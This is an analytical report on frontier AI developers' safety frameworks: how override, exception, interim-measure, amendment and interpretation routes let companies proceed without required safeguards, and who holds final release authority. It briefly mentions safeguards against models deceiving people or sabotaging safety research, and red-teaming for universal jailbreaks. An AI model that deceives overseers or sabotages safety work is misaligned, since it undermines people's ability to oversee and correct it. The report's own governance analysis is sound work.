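# Override, exception and amendment clauses in AI developers' safety frameworks

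## How safety frameworks work and the ways a company can step outside them

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds AI sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Severe risks are those that could harm very many people or cause economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The usual concerns are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or improve themselves beyond human control. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the nonprofit METR counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

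Most of these frameworks require the company to hold a model back when its protections are not ready. They usually also leave the company ways to go ahead anyway, and the value of the commitment depends on what those ways are.

### Thresholds and safeguards

The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The "then" half is the required safeguards, the protections for security and against misuse that must be in place at that threshold.

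OpenAI's biology thresholds, which METR quotes, are an example of this form. A model has "High" capability if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it deploys such a model, and appropriate security controls while it develops one. "Critical" capability includes the ability to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

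Misuse protections such as refusal training and monitoring guard against customers who ask for dangerous help, while security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training, so a theft would remove most of the misuse protections at once.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. Nobody can run the direct experiment, which would have novices try to build a weapon with the model's help. Companies use substitutes, such as question sets or laboratory tasks with harmless materials. These are mostly easier than building a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous in this way, but one that passes might be. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment piece describes a buffer, in which safeguards are required once tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near,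 before it is clearly present.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. For more than three weeks, OpenAI had to decide how to treat Astra without knowing whether it met the threshold.

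The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, separates the threshold for dangerous ability from the test of whether a model with that ability is safe enough to deploy with safeguards in place. The second test tends to be loosely worded. OpenAI, for example, assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Company staff judge both whether a model has reached the threshold and whether it is safe enough to deploy.

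Anthropic has moved away from the strict if-then form. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds, but it separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a policy under which a developer would name the dangerous capabilities it could not yet handle safely and stop scaling up if they appeared before its protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its policy as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting", meaning without needing outside consent, and highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could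 not meet its own safety procedures.

The practice spread through a summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework in late 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

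The Seoul commitments are voluntary, but some jurisdictions now require safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Safety frameworks were designed with exceptions from the beginning. In its 2023 proposal, METR suggested that a developer might keep scaling if it believed that the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other means of preventing it. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. The Carnegie Endowment piece called such provisions "escape clauses" and defended them, arguing that careful companies might otherwise fall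 behind careless ones. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives companies a different kind of flexibility by allowing that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish updates with their reasons.

METR found that by late 2025 all twelve frameworks had an update policy, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and only eight set conditions for halting development.

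### Five routes past an unmet condition

An invented case helps distinguish the routes. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on June 22. On June 1 its testers find that the model gives people with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon. Under its framework, the company may not deploy such a model until its security can keep criminal groups from stealing the weights. The security team needs until August 1 to meet that standard.

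If the company keeps its commitment, it delays the launch by almost six weeks. The weights could still be stolen before then, because they are already on the company's servers. METR's original proposal covered this situation by requiring the developer to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with the same ability until its security had caught up. Under the stricter example commitment in the Carnegie Endowment piece, a developer without adequate security should not even store the model. The invented company's weaker commitment covers only deployment, and the company would still like to launch on June 22.

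An **override** is a decision by those with final authority to proceed despite an unmet condition or an internal adviser's objection. Here the head of safety recommends waiting until August, but the chief executive launches in June anyway. The public learns about the missing security only if the framework or the law requires the company to disclose it, or if an employee talks. The rule's wording doesn't change and it still applies to the next model, though everyone inside the company now knows it was set aside to meet a launch date. The chief executive might instead issue a waiver, which is a formal release from the rule for this one model. A waiver also leaves the rule in place, but it creates a document that a board member or a regulator can later ask to see.

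Outsiders may not know who at a company has the authority to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and one weakness was that the frameworks often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Several companies have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still found that these sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

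An **exception clause** sets out in advance when the company may loosen a requirement or set it aside. A typical ground is that a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The argument is based on marginal risk, the risk one developer adds given the risk that other developers' systems already pose. If the invented company has such a clause, its executives can use it in June only if there is such a rival, so this route may be closed to them. But the company will usually judge for itself whether the rival's model is comparable. What the public learns depends on the clause. The Frontier Model Forum notes that OpenAI's version requires a public acknowledgement and safeguards that remain stronger than the competitor's. The rule still stands after an exception is used, and the company can truthfully say it never broke it, which it could not say after an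 override.

The forum also points to a drawback, which it calls "risk creep". If each developer compares its own model with those others have already released, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing.

**Interim measure.** The company can put a temporary substitute in place until the required safeguard is ready. From June 22 it might keep the weights on fewer machines, cut the number of employees who can reach them, and sell access only to institutions it has vetted. Someone has to decide that these measures are close enough to the required safeguard, and in most companies that would be the same executives who approve the launch. The public may read about the substitute in the documents that accompany the model, but can easily mistake it for an ordinary safeguard. The original requirement still applies and is due on August 1. If the security work slips to November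 and the model stays on sale, the substitute becomes the standard in practice.

**Amendment.** An amendment changes the framework's text, and it is the only one of the five routes that replaces the old rule for all later cases. The invented company's board could approve a new version on June 15 in which security has to stop only lone criminals, or in which the threshold covers only models that can guide a novice through every step of making a weapon. The launch a week later would then comply. If the company publishes the new version, anyone can compare it with the old one. A company that signed the Seoul commitments has also promised to give its reasons for the change.

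Companies can have legitimate reasons to amend a framework. The first thresholds were partly guesses, and the people who proposed them expected revisions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some of the changes tightened the rules, such as the April 29, 2026 version, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from Anthropic's shareholders, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. An amendment's timing is a reason to look closely, but it does not prove evasion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18, eleven days after OpenAI's first warning about Astra, that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The article also described new monitoring with a computing overhead of about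 20%, which would be surprising if OpenAI only wanted looser rules.

**Favourable interpretation.** The last route is to read an ambiguous requirement in the company's own favour, which needs no clause or board vote. For example, a company whose framework restricts "deployment" might decide that opening the model to five thousand preview customers counts as testing. Or it might accept that the model helps with weapons but deny that the help is "significant". At Anthropic, this falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the RSP, whose duties include "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application"; elsewhere the decision may fall to a lawyer or a product manager. The public sees an unchanged framework and a company that reports compliance, although the rule now covers less than it did. The company can use the same reading for its next model.

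OpenAI faced an accusation of this kind in February 2026, after it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* explains that the company treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a High rating also required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place, and that it had therefore violated SB 53. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune (2026), that the group had misread the framework, that the extra safeguards were necessary only under narrower conditions, and that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had published its reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. If the wording is ambiguous, an outsider cannot establish from the text alone that the company broke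 its commitment.

Vague wording makes this route easier to take. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can continue development without an override or an amendment.

In the invented case, four of the five routes put the model on sale on June 22 with the same protection against theft that it had on June 1. Only the interim measure changes the danger. The others change who has to answer for the launch, what outsiders can find out about it, and which rule will apply to the next model. A company can also switch between routes. A law that punishes a developer for breaking its own framework discourages overrides, but it does much less to restrain a board that rewrites the framework first. The clauses therefore need to be assessed together to see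 how much of the commitment they leave in place, starting with who makes the final decision to proceed.

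## Who has the final decision to proceed, and who can reverse it

At the largest AI developers, executives make the final decision to release a model that has crossed a capability threshold. Safety staff advise them, and the board supervises less directly. Of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, only OpenAI states in its framework that the board may reverse such a decision, but it does not promise to tell the board before the launch.

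### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives an advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from different departments. Before a release, staff test the model and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper testing. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes how someone could cause severe harm with the model, which protections guard against this, and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

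The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, who decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, since OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". It is reasonable to stop advisers from blocking a decision by never finishing their review, but the clause sets no deadline that the SAG must miss first, so the CEO could decide on the day the report arrives or earlier.

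The SAG's members also depend on the people they advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who recommends against a major launch needs the same executives' approval to stay on the following year. OpenAI presents these renewable terms as a way to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, and they may well do that. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

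The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the CEO and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". The framework sets no deadline for informing the committee of a decision, so its review can come after the launch.

### Anthropic's two signatures

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment in a Risk Report is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. Before they decide, in-house experts draft the report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify them. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. After approving the report, the CEO and RSO promptly send it, along with the internal feedback,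 to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

Under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to share a decision to proceed with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) "before moving forward". Neither body had a veto, but both could object before the model was released. Version 3.4 contains no such promise. Risk Reports now appear every three to six months instead of with each model, so a model can launch between reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) still has to approve the launch, and Anthropic briefs the LTBT regularly, but the policy does not require Anthropic to tell the Board about the launch at any particular time. Anthropic needs explicit approval from the Board and the LTBT only when the case for proceeding rests largely on marginal risk.

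Besides approving releases, the RSO carries out and interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of violations. Anthropic has limited this last power by letting staff report violations to an executive who does not answer to the RSO, and by requiring that at least one Board member receive any report about the RSO's own conduct.

### Deciders elsewhere

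Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may release a model that has reached a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify this function. The function can also exempt a model from the usual capability assessment if the company is giving it only to a small group of trusted testers.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, which version 3.0 replaced with a vaguer phrase, according to a comparison by Stelling and colleagues. Version 3.1 added a governance section that describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" but does not identify who holds them. Google may have a clear internal procedure, and leaving out the names means it doesn't have to amend the framework whenever it reorganises. But outsiders cannot tell whether the people who accept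 the risk are also responsible for releasing the product on time.

Under the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level, which is based on tests run without safeguards and determines the protections the model needs. One passage lets either of them approve the deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director reports to the Chief AI Officer, and neither passage lets the Director stop a launch that the Chief AI Officer wants. Meta also requires a company-wide risk review before every launch but does not name who conducts it.

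The table sets out these arrangements. Its entries for Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are based on Stelling and colleagues and describe the companies' frameworks as they stood in 2025.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who hears of it, and when | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or the CEO's delegate | Board committee; no time set | Board |
| Anthropic | In-house experts, usually also outsiders | CEO and RSO | Board and LTBT, promptly after approval of a Risk Report | No one named |
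| Google DeepMind | Internal reviewers, with outside experts as needed | Unnamed "governance function" | No one named | No one named |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Board has general compliance oversight; no time set | No one named |
| Microsoft | No standing committee noted | Designated senior executives | Internal audit covers the framework; no time noted | Little or no stated board role |
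| Amazon | No standing committee noted | Senior leadership | Head of the model team, chief security officer and lawyers, when a model exceeds a threshold | Little or no stated board role |
| xAI | No standing committee noted | Unclear | No formal reporting procedure | Little or no stated board role |

Boards can generally instruct or dismiss a chief executive even if the safety framework doesn't mention that power, so a blank in the last column doesn't mean the board has no power. A framework could add a duty to notify the board of a particular release and a standard for judging it.

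### How the final word becomes an override

A company whose framework has no exception clause can still proceed if one person makes the final decision. OpenAI's strictest rule is an example. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Suppose no rival has a comparable model, so OpenAI cannot use its exception for marginal risk. The rule still applies only if OpenAI finds that the model has reached Critical. The SAG may be convinced that it has, but the CEO makes "all final decisions" and can conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Development then continues without a waiver or an amendment, and OpenAI has formally followed its framework.

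One could read the CEO's authority more narrowly, as the last word on questions of judgment but not a right to ignore a rule whose conditions are plainly met. A CEO who agreed that the model was Critical and carried on anyway would then be breaking the framework. This reading is probably fairer, and it would matter if the evidence were overwhelming. In most cases, though, applying the threshold and assessing the safeguards both require judgment, so the CEO would seldom need to break the rule openly to proceed.

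OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's SB 53, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk. For details of who decides on deployment, however, it refers to the separate Preparedness Framework, which makes the CEO responsible for accepting the remaining risk. Once the CEO has accepted a risk, a regulator would struggle to show that OpenAI's own framework made it unacceptable. OpenAI must document why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that conclusion, so the regulator could challenge the reasoning, but it would have no fixed level of risk to measure the decision against.

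### Who settles ambiguities

The power to interpret a framework can matter as much as the power to approve a release. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said that where the text was "unintentionally ambiguous", it would follow the judgment of the RSO or the CEO and aim to clarify the passage in the next update. In practice, the same two people would also decide whether a passage was unintentionally ambiguous. The footnote doesn't cover what happens if they disagree.

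The footnote's most useful part was the promise to clarify. If Anthropic kept that promise, outsiders would eventually see how the company had interpreted the passage and could object. Version 3.4 still makes interpretation one of the RSO's duties, but it no longer includes the footnote or the promise. An interpretation can now apply to multiple releases without ever appearing in the policy.

Anthropic must publish an extra risk analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If a new model did slightly better on biology questions but completed long laboratory-planning tasks twice as often, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could reasonably decide either way on whether the difference was significant. If the RSO decided it was not, the public might have to wait months for the next regular Risk Report to read about the model's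 dangers.

When it is unclear whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final determination. The SAG otherwise only makes recommendations, though OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair who would settle the matter. The framework has no similar provision for other unclear passages, such as those disputed after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

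Courts often read ambiguous contract wording against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to be clear. Developers face much less of this pressure because they usually interpret their own frameworks without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

### What the twelve-framework study found

In a study at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues measured how much independent oversight companies had put in writing. They grouped 65 criteria into four equally weighted areas, including governance. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, giving firm promises higher scores than discretionary wording. One researcher scored governance first, and two others then reviewed all the scores.

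The study assessed only what companies had published, so an excellent framework would score well even if the company ignored it, and careful but unpublished procedures would earn no credit. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance. The study discloses this, and readers can check for favouritism in the published reasons for each score.

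The median governance score was 20%, with a range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Companies were best at describing how they decide whether to launch, and nine of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. They did much worse at giving anyone the means to challenge the decision. OpenAI received 90% for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, but only 50% for the group's ability to push back against management. The researchers noted that leadership could act without the group. Even so, 50% was the joint highest score for the ability to push back, and seven companies received 10% or less.

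Nine companies scored zero on whether they had an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), but the researchers could not tell whether the RSO's job was to make decisions or to challenge them. The policy's wording suggests the RSO makes them, since the RSO approves releases alongside the CEO, and an officer who has approved a release is poorly placed to review that decision independently.

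Board oversight was rare. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% for a board committee on risk. Anthropic scored 75% for having a further oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and the researchers credited it for informing the trustees of decisions before deployment. They were scoring version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so that credit may no longer be deserved. The score also doesn't reflect the LTBT's newer power to request outside reviews.

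Internal auditors work for a company but are independent of the people whose decisions they check. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for involving them. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit, but it was unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check whether staff had followed the procedure. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year but limits it to procedure, so the review would not catch a badly mistaken risk assessment if the CEO and RSO had taken all the required steps before approving it.

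A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75%, far above the median. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow much of this from banking or aviation, which have had risk officers and auditors for decades. This seems right, though the researchers also note that some of the strongest provisions come from companies with less advanced models, and that it's easier to promise a strict procedure when you don't expect to need it soon.

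### The case for a single decider

The usual defence of these arrangements is that someone has to decide, and that a named executive can act quickly and is easier to hold responsible than a committee. A committee can stall, and its members can blame one another when a decision turns out badly. For example, under OpenAI's fast-track procedure, the SAG's chair works with leadership on an immediate response if a severe risk develops suddenly. A chief executive with final authority can also be more cautious than the advisers, by stopping a launch they have cleared.

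These are good reasons to have one person decide, but weaker reasons to let that person proceed when everyone responsible for safety objects. Naver's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. Anthropic keeps the decision with executives but requires the Board and LTBT to approve certain marginal-risk cases. It could extend that requirement to other high-risk releases without involving the trustees in day-to-day management. This would delay those releases somewhat, which might be serious if a competitor was about to launch, but a few days should be tolerable for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

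The other part of the defence is that boards supervise the executives. How much this helps depends largely on timing, because the right to reverse a release decision is much less useful after launch than before it. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back the answers users have already received. Meta also publishes the weights of some models, and no board can recall them once people have downloaded them. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision but is not guaranteed advance notice. Anthropic's older policy gave its Board advance notice but did not state that the Board could reverse a decision.

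Outsiders would also find it hard to know when an executive had overruled the advisers. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's tests and limits, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Anyone could see that the card was missing, but if OpenAI's CEO launched a model against the SAG's advice, the usual documents could all appear on time. OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. But the framework does not expressly require OpenAI to tell the public that the SAG objected.

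OpenAI could close much of this gap by sending the SAG's recommendation to the board committee a few days before each launch. The CEO would still decide, but the directors could reverse the decision in time to prevent the harm.

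## Interim measures: continuing before the required safeguards are ready

A company often learns that a model needs stronger safeguards only after building it, and sometimes after customers have started using it. Building those safeguards can take months. An interim measure is a temporary substitute that lets the company continue in the meantime. The fullest written example is section 6.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "comprehensive rewrite", replaced it in February 2026, but the older text shows most clearly how such a clause works and where it is weak.

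### What version 2.2 required

Version 2.2 grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, had a deployment standard to protect against persistent attempts at misuse and a security standard to protect against theft of the weights by criminals, terrorists and most other attackers short of a state programme aimed at the company. A model had to meet both standards if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

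Section 6.2 applied whenever Anthropic decided that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards but could not put them in place immediately. Anthropic could make that decision without firm evidence of danger, because it had promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model had not.

The company could then use a substitute that gave "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard but was faster or simpler to set up. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had to approve it and share their plan with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). To prevent misuse, the company might block some responses, send questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model, or make automated monitoring more sensitive. To prevent theft, it might move the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network that met the ASL-3 standard.

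A quick interim measure can protect as well as a permanent safeguard that takes longer to build, because much of the work on the permanent one goes into stopping dangerous uses without hindering legitimate ones. A company can skip that work by sending every virology question to a weaker model, which gives worse answers to vaccine researchers as well as to anyone trying to make a weapon. Similarly, one isolated network is easier to defend than a whole company's computers, though it makes the model awkward for staff to use.

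If no substitute measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers, replace it with a model below the threshold, and bring it back only once it could meet the deployment standard. If the problem was security, Anthropic would delete the weights. It expected to need these steps rarely. Deletion would waste an entire training run, so executives would have a strong reason to judge some substitute adequate.

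Section 6.2 left executives some discretion. A substitute had to give the same assurance as ASL-3, but withdrawal or deletion followed only if substitutes could not "adequately mitigate risk". The section did not cover a measure that executives considered adequate but that was somewhat weaker than ASL-3. Such a measure would fail the condition for a substitute without triggering withdrawal or deletion.

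Anthropic also promised that while a model lacked ASL-3 security, it would not train another with comparable or greater capabilities. It would monitor new models during pretraining, the long first phase of training, and pause if one matched the existing model's capabilities. This was the most forceful part of the clause because slow security work would delay the company's research. An isolated network might let Anthropic keep the model it had, but the pause would last until it had implemented the full security standard. The pause did not apply to the deployment standard, so Anthropic could continue training better models even if the current one had only temporary protection against misuse.

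When several substitutes met the safety criteria, Anthropic would choose the one that changed least for customers. This is sensible if the options are equally safe, but their safety is hard to measure. Suppose the CEO and RSO are almost certain that blocking all virology questions is enough, and only fairly confident that more sensitive monitoring is. If they accept both, they must choose the monitoring because it disrupts customers less. Choosing the less disruptive option also means fewer complaints about blocked answers, which would have given the company a reason to finish the permanent safeguard.

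### The earlier rule for underestimated models

Version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) had a different rule for a deployed model that proved more capable than its tests had suggested. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a risk serious enough to count as a safety emergency. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. It would then conduct a detailed post-mortem and change its policy to prevent a repeat.

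Anthropic thought existing customers could usually keep using the model because its tests would give an early warning. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It planned to retest after every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning in one test should still be within the margin at the next.

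This rule was for models whose abilities the tests had underestimated, and those same tests might also have overstated the remaining margin. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence.

Version 2.2 required more protection than version 1.0, because a substitute had to match the full standard rather than only a minimum. But section 6.2 included neither the freeze on new customers nor the post-mortem. The freeze would have cost Anthropic sales while the problem lasted, and the post-mortem would have required it to work out why its tests had failed.

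### Deployment with no end date

Section 6.2 set no time limit on interim measures. If Anthropic had found the ASL-3 deployment standard too difficult to meet, it could have kept selling the model under interim measures indefinitely. But those measures had to give the same assurance as the standard. If they did, the public would have lost nothing however long they stayed in place, and withdrawing the model would have inconvenienced customers without improving safety.

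This reply is convincing when the executives approve the substitute, but less so six months later. By then, attackers may have shared ways around a filter, the company may have connected the model to new products, and staff with urgent work may have obtained exceptions to the isolated network. Anthropic required itself to fix newly discovered weaknesses in its permanent safeguards promptly and to re-approve those safeguards at least once a year. Section 6.2 contained no such requirements for temporary safeguards.

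| Under version 2.2 | Full ASL-3 safeguards | Interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A report making the case that the safeguards meet the standard | None specified |
| Approval | CEO and RSO | CEO and RSO |
| When the Board and LTBT hear | Before the company proceeds | No time specified |
| Review | At least once a year | None specified |

The missing end date matters most for safeguards against misuse. A company without ASL-3 security has to pause training, which is costly and gives it a reason to finish the work. A company that lacks only the deployment standard doesn't face that pressure, because it can keep selling its current model and training the next one.

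### Judging whether a substitute is equal

The equal-assurance condition depends on the judgment of whoever applies it, and under version 2.2 that was the CEO and RSO. The Board and LTBT would see the plan, but section 6.2 gave them no power to reject it. The same policy set a higher bar for a similar decision. Before giving trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards, Anthropic had to "demonstrate" that alternative controls gave equivalent assurance.

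It would have been difficult to show that a substitute was equal to the ASL-3 standard because the standard contained few numbers. Red-teaming, in which experts try to break through the safeguards, had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic did not specify how many hours the experts should spend or what would count as a failure, so two honest testers could disagree about whether the same substitute met the standard.

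METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies to adapt, has a more concrete test for chemical and biological risks. Before deployment, the company checks that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards. A company could test a temporary substitute the same way, but 2,000 hours would take ten people five weeks of full-time work, and an interim measure is meant to provide protection sooner. A shorter test might be a reasonable compromise if the approval also expired soon.

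### Continuing under current frameworks

Anthropic still uses a form of the equality condition. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, which Anthropic (2026) listed as current on December 2, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protections remain at least as robust, and will publish updates in its Risk Reports. The published updates give outsiders something to check, unlike a plan shared only with the Board and LTBT.

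A higher threshold covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic has not committed to following that recommendation unilaterally, so it does not need an interim measure to proceed without those safeguards.

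OpenAI's August 2026 pause did not cover internal work with Astra that met the company's new security controls. The controls thus served as a kind of interim measure while OpenAI decided whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

METR's template is based mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the template, a company does not proceed while it considers a risk unacceptable or expects it to become so soon. If the model is already on the market, the company will "restrict, withdraw, or recall" it as necessary. The condition depends on the remaining risk rather than on a particular safeguard, so a company could keep a model on the market if a substitute safeguard made the risk acceptable. The company itself would usually decide whether the substitute was enough.

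METR's template does set a six-month deadline in a related case. A company may test a new model less thoroughly if it closely resembles an older one with an established safety record. If the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the company must find another reference model or complete the full assessment within six months. The new model can presumably stay on sale during that time unless the company finds its risk unacceptable.

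A company can also wait until the safeguards are ready. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic postponed its latest model to build stronger protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is narrower than a pause in training. Amodei had also said that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, for four months on safety grounds (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

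A developer that is slow to finish the required safeguards can keep selling the model in the meantime if its interim measures have no end date. If it had to delay the model instead, customers would have to wait until the safeguards were ready.

### Repair deadlines in aviation

Airlines have long been allowed to fly a plane with certain equipment broken if the item appears on the plane's Minimum Equipment List. The list also gives any precautions the crew or mechanics must take. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own list, which may be stricter but not looser. Safety equipment that is not on the airline's list must work before the plane leaves.

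The FAA sorts the listed items into four repair categories. An airline has three consecutive days to repair a category B item, ten for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day the fault is recorded. Category A items each have their own limit. An airline with the FAA's authorisation can extend the limits for categories B and C, but must notify the agency within 24 hours. It cannot extend the limits for A and D itself.

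The deadline changes what happens if nobody acts. If the airline has neither repaired a category C item nor obtained an extension within ten days, the plane stays on the ground, and nobody has to prove that the risk has grown. Under section 6.2, the model would stay on sale until someone at Anthropic decided that the substitute was no longer good enough.

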